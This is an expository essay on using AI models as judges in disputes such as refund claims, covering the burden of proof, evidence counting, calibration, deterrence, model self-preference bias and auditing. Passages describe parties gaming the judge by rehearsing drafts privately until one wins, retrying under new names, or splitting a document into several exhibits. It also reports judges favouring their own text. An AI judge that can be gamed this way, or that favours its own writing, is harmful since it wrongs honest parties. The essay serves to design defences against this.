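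As in the blood-type example, the 20 percent depends on which group the platform counts, such as all refund claims or only those against this seller. The figure should come from inspections of returned goods. If the platform counted its own refusals as false claims, each refusal would make further refusals more likely.

One problem in both invented cases is that there is so little evidence. A single ticket stub would overturn the 50.1 percent. The economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished how much evidence there is from how strongly it favours a conclusion. An AI judge can start from an accurate base rate, show it to both parties, and still require the party with the burden of proof to supply some evidence that depends on what happened in the particular case. Without that evidence, the party should lose, however favourable the base rate.

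### Ten reviews and one source

Multiplying ratios greatly overstates the evidence when several items come from one source. Suppose the buyer submits ten online reviews from people who say this seller sent them broken cameras, and each review alone has a ratio of 2. If the reviews were independent, their combined ratio would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If one person wrote the first review and nine others copied it, the combined ratio is only 2, because the copies would appear whether or not the first review was true. Even ten real customers would not justify 1,024 here, because their reviews all concern the seller's general habits and not this camera.

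To solve this problem, a judge needs to know where the reports came from, because reading them more carefully isn't enough. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no rule based only on the reports can always handle both copies and independent reports correctly. Suppose two matching reports are worth 2 each. Together they are worth 2 if one writer copied the other and 4 if both checked for themselves, but the reports look the same in both cases.

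*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) traces each source's support for the claim to its origin and counts the separate origins. Two reporters who interview different witnesses to the same event count as two, while a newspaper that reprints an agency story adds nothing to the count. The operator also has to verify these origins where it can, for example by checking that each reviewer bought something from the seller. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed origin changes how much weight models give to evidence even when the origin is unconfirmed.

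### Whether AI models count copies as confirmation

Smaller and older models often do. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models on 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models could rely only on the reports in front of them. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
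|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical copies | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies and a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

For the two Gemini models, the increases in acceptance from one report to three copies were not statistically significant, and Flash had little room to rise. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate fell from 64 percent to zero. This seems to be an overcorrection, because three copies deserve as much belief as one report. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the drop does not suggest that Pro had detected the lies.

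Filtering out copies before the judge sees them worked better for the smaller models. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and showed the judge one report from each group of copies. Phi4's acceptance of false claims fell from around 60 percent to 9 percent when the reports were plain copies, and to 14 percent when an AI had reworded them. Its acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points, though Llama 3.2's fell by 10. Comparing the wording alone had missed every AI rewrite, so the filter also checked whether a later report named people, places or organisations that the earlier one didn't. Rewrites with invented details got past the filter more often, and phi4 accepted 34 percent of the false claims in that test. The filter can't detect when people agree on a lie and write it up separately.

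A party may gain influence by splitting up a single document. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) reports experiments on four small models that saw the same 160 words from one source either as one record or as four. Splitting the words increased their influence by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging text from four sources into one record reduced its influence by 9 to 32 points. A contractor could therefore gain by uploading one report as four exhibits, so the system should group exhibits by source before the judge reads them.

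The best recent models can handle copied reports almost perfectly when they know exactly how the reports are related. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models three reports from each of two sources, and each report had a 65 percent chance of being right. The prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other, so the researchers could calculate the correct answer. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched it closely. For three agreeing reports from the same source, the table shows how many independent reports they were worth and how many the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as.

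| Correlation between reports from one source | Correct value | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Shao and colleagues also told the models to count each source only once. This instruction helped Haiku when the reports were copies and hurt it when they were independent. It also made the two strongest models less accurate on the independent cases, because they followed it and discarded good evidence, and their typical error rose to about 21 percentage points. An operator should therefore tell a strong model how the reports are related and let it work out how much weight to give them.

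Other tests suggest that models don't always use the information they have about sources. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes medical fact-checking models that can recognise that two reports come from the same trial and still count them as independent. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave models sources that disagreed and varied whether the reports rested on independent evidence. This shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. Its choices depended almost entirely on the sources' track records and the timing of events. The disputes had no single right answer, so the test can't show which model judged best, but an operator can't assume that a newer model will give independence more weight.

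### Whether 88 percent means 88 percent

A threshold of 75 percent is useful only if the judge's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 88 percent of the claims it rates at 88 percent are true. Linna and Linna see poor calibration as a serious obstacle to applying the burden of proof, because an overconfident judge won't recognise that a claim is unproved.

Calibration varies between models, and a good result on an easy task may not hold on a harder one. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions, and two of them gave better probabilities than the human tester. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, though it was somewhat underconfident. Newer models were not always better calibrated. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both got 97 percent right on a simple chart-reading quiz, but Sol's average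 confidence was 98 percent and Fable 5's was 89 percent. When the models had to find answers in a full collection of financial documents, Sol was right 79 percent of the time and Fable 5 78 percent. Sánchez warns that a model doing such work may state the same confidence whether it is right or wrong. The document test had only 41 questions, but it is closer than the quiz to the work of judging a dispute file.

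Overconfident probabilities can still rank claims usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), a model attempting open mathematical conjectures gave itself an average 62 percent chance of success and succeeded about 10 percent of the time. It still tended to give higher chances to the problems it went on to solve. An operator can correct overconfidence with data from its own cases. Suppose the judge rates 200 claims at about 88 percent, and technicians who inspect the cameras find that 140 are valid. The operator should then read 88 percent as 70 percent, which falls short of the higher threshold. The inspections must include claims the judge refused, because otherwise the operator won't learn about honest buyers who lost.

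### Letting the judge answer "not proved"

An AI judge must also be able to report that the evidence doesn't settle the question. The simulated hearing described earlier sometimes based its verdicts on passages about other claims. Xu's models often picked a side when the evidence conflicted, even though the prompt explained the "conflicting" answer in detail and gave three examples of it. When the prompt only listed the possible answers, the models picked a side on 59 to 64 percent of such claims.

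Requiring high confidence did not solve this problem. In Xu's study, a panel of older models rejected the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, with an average confidence of 96 percent, although the file included an exception for lung patients who wore N-95 masks for long periods. When Xu asked separately whether the evidence supported both sides, two newer models identified the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had wrongly picked a side. Having models break the claim into parts before giving a verdict corrected only about half of these errors.

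It may therefore help to have ordinary code make the final decision instead of the model. The model can list the evidence, identify shared sources and estimate a probability, and the code can correct that probability and apply the burden and threshold. The operator still has to test the whole system on files with too little evidence, because the code will apply the rule even when the estimate is bad.

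"Not proved" should mean only that the party with the burden did not reach the threshold. Under the 75 percent rule, a buyer loses even if the claim is 65 percent likely to be true. The platform shouldn't record that buyer as dishonest or count the claim as false when it calculates base rates. It should state in its decision which fact remained uncertain and what evidence might have settled it.

Explicit burdens and standards of proof carry over fully to AI judges, because they stop a fact-finder from presenting a guess as a finding and don't require a jury, oath or live witness. The threshold for proof depends on how much weight each kind of error is given, which is a value judgement. Evidence can't show how many honest buyers a platform should turn away to stop one fraud. The operator also has a stake in the answer, because it affects how many buyers and sellers stay. The operator should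 therefore publish the weights it has chosen, the threshold that follows from them and which party carries each burden, so that people can object to the choice before it decides their case.

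## Making false evidence costly and decisions reviewable

A standard of proof determines what happens to a false claim once somebody has made it. Courts also try to discourage false claims by punishing the people who make them. To punish them, a court must know who the speaker is and have some chance of catching the lie, whereas an online platform may know only the speaker's email address.

### Oaths, perjury and false filings

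The oath turns a witness's lie into perjury. According to the US Congressional Research Service (2024), two of the three main federal perjury statutes punish false statements made under oath about something that matters to the proceeding. The third punishes getting someone else to make one. Each carries up to five years in prison.

Few people are prosecuted for perjury. The Scottish Government's *Statistics for perjury charges* lists eight people prosecuted mainly for perjury, or for inducing it, in the five years to 2019–20. Courts convicted six and sent two into custody. In England and Wales, Hansard (1999), the record of Parliament, gives 238 prosecutions and 173 convictions for 1997. The Ministry of Justice's *Family Courts* (2017) records 16 prosecutions for perjury in the family courts in 2016. The reference publisher EBSCO describes perjury as possibly one of the most common felonies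 in the United States and one of the least prosecuted.

Nobody knows how many witnesses lie, so these figures don't give the chance of being caught. But if 1,000 people (an invented number) lied under oath in Scotland each year, prosecutors would have charged about one in 600. A buyer who fills in a refund form usually hasn't sworn to anything. A false claim may still be fraud, but the police are unlikely to investigate a $400 claim.

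Judges punish false court filings more readily because they can do it within the case. Matthew Elliott lost the right to file electronically over hidden text. In a divorce dispute, a man cited four court decisions that a lawyer had already told him did not exist, and the court made him pay his former wife, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec man ordered to pay $1,000* (2026). A Nova Scotia court threw out an appeal over misleading filings that the appellant blamed on AI, according to Mach (2026), in *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant’s appeal*. A lawyer had to pay much more, according to Wilson (2026), in *Ontario lawyer ordered to pay $31,150 after submitting AI-fabricated case law*.

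The three Canadian cases concerned made-up or misleading filings. An invented court decision is easy to expose because anyone can look it up, but a false invoice or a staged photo is much harder to expose, so the threat of a sanction is a weaker deterrent.

### What a fake has to cost

Suppose a fake photo raises a buyer's chance of a $400 refund from 20 to 70 percent. The fake is then worth

(0.70 − 0.20) × $400 = $200

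to the buyer. The 70 percent already allows for fakes that the platform catches and refuses. A buyer who cares only about money will be deterred if

penalty > $200 ÷ chance of being caught

If the platform catches 5 percent of fakes, the penalty must exceed $4,000. If it catches half, anything over $400 is enough.

A platform usually can't collect $4,000 from a buyer, and closing the account does little to deter someone who can open another in five minutes. Heavy penalties also hurt honest buyers who are wrongly accused. If the platform wrongly accuses 1 percent of honest buyers, a $4,000 penalty costs each honest buyer $40 on average, while a $400 penalty costs $4. Catching more fakes is therefore better than raising the penalty, as long as the extra checks don't lead the platform to accuse many more honest buyers.

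Deterrence also makes the remaining evidence more informative. The easily forged photo had a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 because 60 percent of false claimants could supply one. If fear of a penalty cuts that share to 15 percent, the ratio rises to 6, although the photos look the same as before.

### Rehearsing before the judge

A party facing an AI judge may be able to rehearse on the same model or a similar one, as with the American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator, and submit only the draft that wins. The operator sees one ordinary submission. This is the most important difference between an AI judge and a jury for deterrence, because the party can fail many times in private without risking a penalty.

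A party can also retry openly under new names. If a false claim succeeds 10 percent of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent

If the judge's answers to the same file vary at random, the attempts are independent, and the operator can protect itself by running the judge five times on each submission and taking the majority answer. A claim that wins 10 percent of single runs wins a majority of five less than 1 percent of the time, so a party who submits it twenty times has only about a 16 percent chance of winning at least once. Majority voting doesn't help against a draft that a party has already tested until it wins nearly every run.

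Researchers call the study of this kind of adjustment strategic classification. "Strategic Classification" (2016), by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting people, and Contestant changes what Jury sees whenever the change costs less than acceptance is worth. Jury therefore needs a rule that gives the right answer after Contestant has adjusted to it.

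Suppose an AI judge scores each buyer's file from 0 to 100. Before buyers adjust their files, valid claims score at least 60 and false ones score less. If each extra point costs $20, a buyer who stands to win $400 can add up to 20 points without spending more than the claim is worth. The judge therefore has to raise its threshold from 60 to 80 to keep out false claims. A buyer whose valid claim scores 65 must now spend $300 to reach the threshold.

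"The Social Cost of Strategic Classification" (Smitha Milli and colleagues, 2019) analyses this harm. In its model, a decision-maker who gains accuracy by guarding against such adjustments also adds to the burden on people who deserve to be accepted. That burden can be heavier for groups whose improvements cost more. In the example, a buyer who pays $40 a point can add only 10 points, so a valid claim that starts at 65 loses.

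AI drafting and rehearsal make extra points cheap. At $2 a point, $400 would buy 200 points, and no threshold on the scale could separate valid claims from false ones. The operator has to base the decision on evidence that remains expensive to fake, such as a scan that the courier supplies directly, and give very little credit for how well a party presents its case.

### What each remedy costs honest people

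| Remedy | What it makes harder | Who may suffer unfairly |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Returning under a new name | People without accepted documents, or with good reason to protect their privacy |
| Deposit | Making many unlikely claims | People without spare cash |
| Limit on resubmission | Retrying a claim that failed | People who left something out by mistake |
| Random audit | Getting away with a convincing fake | People who wait longer or face a false accusation |
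| Change of judging model | Rehearsing on a known model | People whose case a different model would have decided in their favour |

A deposit works well against repeated attempts with a low chance of success. A false claim with a 10 percent chance of winning $400 brings in $40 on average, but a buyer who forfeits a $45 deposit with every refusal loses $40.50 on average. An honest buyer with an 80 percent chance of winning forfeits an average of $9. But the deposit would have to exceed $933 to deter someone whose fake succeeds 70 percent of the time. Keeping the deposit after every refusal also punishes honest buyers who couldn't prove their claim. If the platform keeps it only after finding dishonesty, deterrence again depends on catching the fake.

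Verified identity makes the other penalties possible, because a banned buyer can't easily come back. It doesn't stop someone from using a relative's account or rehearsing privately. Courts limit repeated attempts: after a final judgment, they normally refuse to hear the same claim between the same parties again. A platform can copy this rule but let a party reopen a case once if they have further evidence and a good reason for not submitting it earlier.

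Random audits are the most useful of these remedies against a convincing fake, because technicians examine the camera instead of the file. If they inspect 10 percent of returned cameras and recognise 80 percent of the false claims among them, the platform catches 8 percent of false claims. It then needs a penalty of $2,500 to deter a fake worth $200. If the platform can collect at most $500, it has to catch 40 percent of false claims, which means inspecting half the cameras. Inspections at $30 each would then add $15 to the average cost of a claim. The selection has to be random because a party could practise avoiding any published trigger for an inspection.

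Changing the judging model without notice makes rehearsal less reliable. But in "Strategic Classification in the Dark" (2021), Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues showed that hiding a rule can lead to more errors than publishing it, because people respond to their guess about the rule and the designer may not foresee those responses. The operator can therefore publish the burden of proof, the threshold and the list of required evidence, and keep only the choice of model private.

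### When the judge likes a party's writing

Switching the judging model helps less if all models prefer the same writing. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and by the same five models. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 percent of the time, while human judges chose them 36 percent of the time. The models' extra preference for their own text averaged about 2 percentage points and could be due to chance. The analysis would probably have detected a preference of 3.4 points or more.

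Other experiments have found stronger preferences for a model's own text. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) reports a test in which models compared human-written résumés with versions they had written themselves. After controlling for quality, major models showed a bias of 67 to 82 percent towards their own versions. In simulations, applicants who used the employer's model were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. Preferences among different models' versions were much less consistent. Much of the advantage may therefore come from using AI at all, as Żatuchin's result also suggests.

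The direction of the bias also varies between models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of equal quality. Eight favoured their own text, nine disfavoured it and three showed almost no bias. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that judges from four families of open models gave other models in their own family an extra 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points of support. Text from the same family was easier for the judges to predict, and controlling for this reduced the measured effect by 61 percent.

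Strong evidence in the file can reduce these preferences. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine of them score the letters. The largest average preference for one model's letters fell by almost three quarters when the evaluators also saw the candidates' CVs. Even then, the worst pairing of models pushed about 1.8 of 25 well-qualified candidates behind weaker ones. Small models that people can run free on a laptop did worst.

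In a refund dispute, this bias could hurt a buyer who writes a complaint unaided while the merchant's AI drafts a polished reply. Hiding who wrote each statement won't help much. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding authorship removed only about 8 percent of models' bias towards their own answers. Rewriting both sides' statements in one style does more. It cut self-preference by a third to a half in research that Żatuchin cites, but the parties would have to confirm that the rewriting hadn't changed their meaning. Having both sides fill in a form with dates, events and exhibits is simpler and reduces the influence of writing style.

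A court's remedy for a biased judge is recusal, in which the judge steps aside. American federal judges must do so when someone could reasonably question their impartiality, and a judge who had written one party's brief would have to step aside. If the same rule applied to models, a merchant could draft its file with every leading model except one, and so choose the judge. Measuring a model's bias is more sensible than disqualifying it for having helped a party. The operator should replace a model when its developer is a party to the dispute, and send the case to an outside body when the operator has a direct stake in who wins.

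### The Quebec award

On April 22, 2026, Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec*. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

The operator of a residence for adults claimed about C$1.2 million from a health authority for the period before its first resident arrived. Their agreement required written notice of a dispute within 90 days, but the operator gave notice almost three years after the authority had refused to pay. The arbitrator dismissed the claim as late. To support his reasoning, he cited three court judgments, an article and an arbitration award, none of which existed. The reference numbers of the judgments led to unrelated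 cases.

The health authority argued that the court needed an expert to conclude that the arbitrator had used AI. Sheehan disagreed, because the claimants only had to show that AI use was more likely than not. Since all the legal authorities behind the arbitrator's reasoning were invented, he concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to review the result.

The court annulled the award because the procedure was faulty. Judges in Quebec can't set aside an award merely because the arbitrator misread the law, but the parties had chosen this arbitrator from a list of ten and were entitled to his decision. Sheehan accepted that arbitrators may use clerks, researchers and AI tools as long as they remain responsible for the reasons. He added that minor use of AI, or a few wrong citations, might not justify annulment. He ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. The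 claimants may lose again, because a higher court, as Sheehan noted, had upheld a similar notice requirement in a construction contract.

Invented citations exposed this arbitrator's reliance on AI. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone would detect excessive reliance without such obvious mistakes. An arbitrator who corrected the citations and adopted everything else would leave almost no trace. Quebec's courts have since restricted judges' use of generative AI, according to Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning*, but guidelines don't solve the problem of how to detect it.

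The ruling may not help parties who agreed to an AI decision. Arbitration Matters' commentary *Québec* suggests they would have very little room to seek annulment, since the procedure they chose was followed. The American Arbitration Association still promises that a human arbitrator will review and sign the award in its service. Two lawyers writing in Law360 (2025) expect challenges over whether the arbitrator exercised independent judgment. A log of what the arbitrator opened, questioned and changed would help show whether they did.

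### Reasons and appeals

Sheehan's judgment quotes two arguments for written reasons. People who try to justify a first impression often discover that it is wrong, and the losing side needs to know the reasons to decide whether to challenge the result. The first argument is weaker for an AI judge, which can write fluent reasons for either side, but the second applies in full. For example, a buyer who reads that the courier's scan was decisive can point out that the scan was of another parcel.

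An operator can test whether the judge's stated reasons match what influenced its decision by rerunning the case without the exhibit cited as decisive. If the judge's probability hardly changes, the stated reasons are probably misleading, unless another exhibit proves the same thing.

Reasons for a decision are of little use unless someone can act on them. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that Canada's Federal Court found that a nonexistent citation had undermined an adjudicator's decision about a man who had lived in Canada since 2016.

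Appeal courts usually defer to the trial judge's findings of fact, partly because the trial judge saw the witnesses. An AI judge that read only documents has no such advantage, so the reviewer should look at the whole file without seeing the first decision.

Another AI model is a limited substitute for a human reviewer. The simulated hearings run by Pavlíček and colleagues corrected some of the single judges' mistakes but also overturned some correct verdicts. Using an auditor from a different model family did not make its errors more independent of the judge's. An appeal is more likely to correct a mistake if it brings in new evidence, such as a technician's inspection or the missing original of a document.

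### Auditing an AI judge

Appeals miss the errors that nobody challenges, so an operator also needs audits. An auditor can plant false claims and valid claims of similar difficulty among realistic test files. These tests should run on a copy of the system, so that no real party has to answer an invented claim.

The auditor should count errors against each side separately. Suppose two judges each decide 200 valid and 200 false refund claims, and a wrong refund costs three times as much as a wrong refusal.

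| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims refused | 60 | 40 |
| False claims paid | 20 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Total cost of errors | 120 | 160 |

Judge A is better under these weights, although it is harder on honest buyers. A single accuracy figure would not show either fact. Small tests can also mislead, since a judge that makes no mistakes on 100 files could still have an error rate of around 3 percent.

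Next, the auditor can reverse the labels. In a dispute over whether the two sides agreed to share a repair bill, the auditor swaps "buyer" and "seller" without changing the evidence or the burden of proof. The same person should still win. The auditor should also change which side's statement comes first. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55 percent of comparisons. The models in that experiment are old, but the test takes little effort to run. Finally, the auditor can have several drafting tools, and a person writing without one, present the same facts. Comparing the judge's decisions on these versions shows how much it rewards style.

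Rehearsal needs a separate test because an average success rate doesn't show how many false claims can win after rewording. The auditor can submit each planted false claim in twenty differently worded versions and count how many claims win at least once. If 10 percent of all submissions succeed, it could be that one false claim in ten always wins, or that nearly nine in ten win at least once, which would make the system much easier to exploit.

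Some files should lack the decisive evidence, as in the fact-checking test by Pavlíček and colleagues. A refund dispute tests this more cleanly than fact-checking does, because a model may know from its training whether a public claim is true, but not whether a particular camera was broken.

Human review needs an audit too. An auditor can put a decisive error into each of 40 draft decisions and count how many the reviewers correct. If they correct only 10, they catch a quarter of such errors, whatever human control the rules require. Reviewers need enough time to read the exhibits and the authority to reverse the result, including any payment the platform has already made. They should also review a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed, and the operator must not judge their work by how often they agree with the AI.
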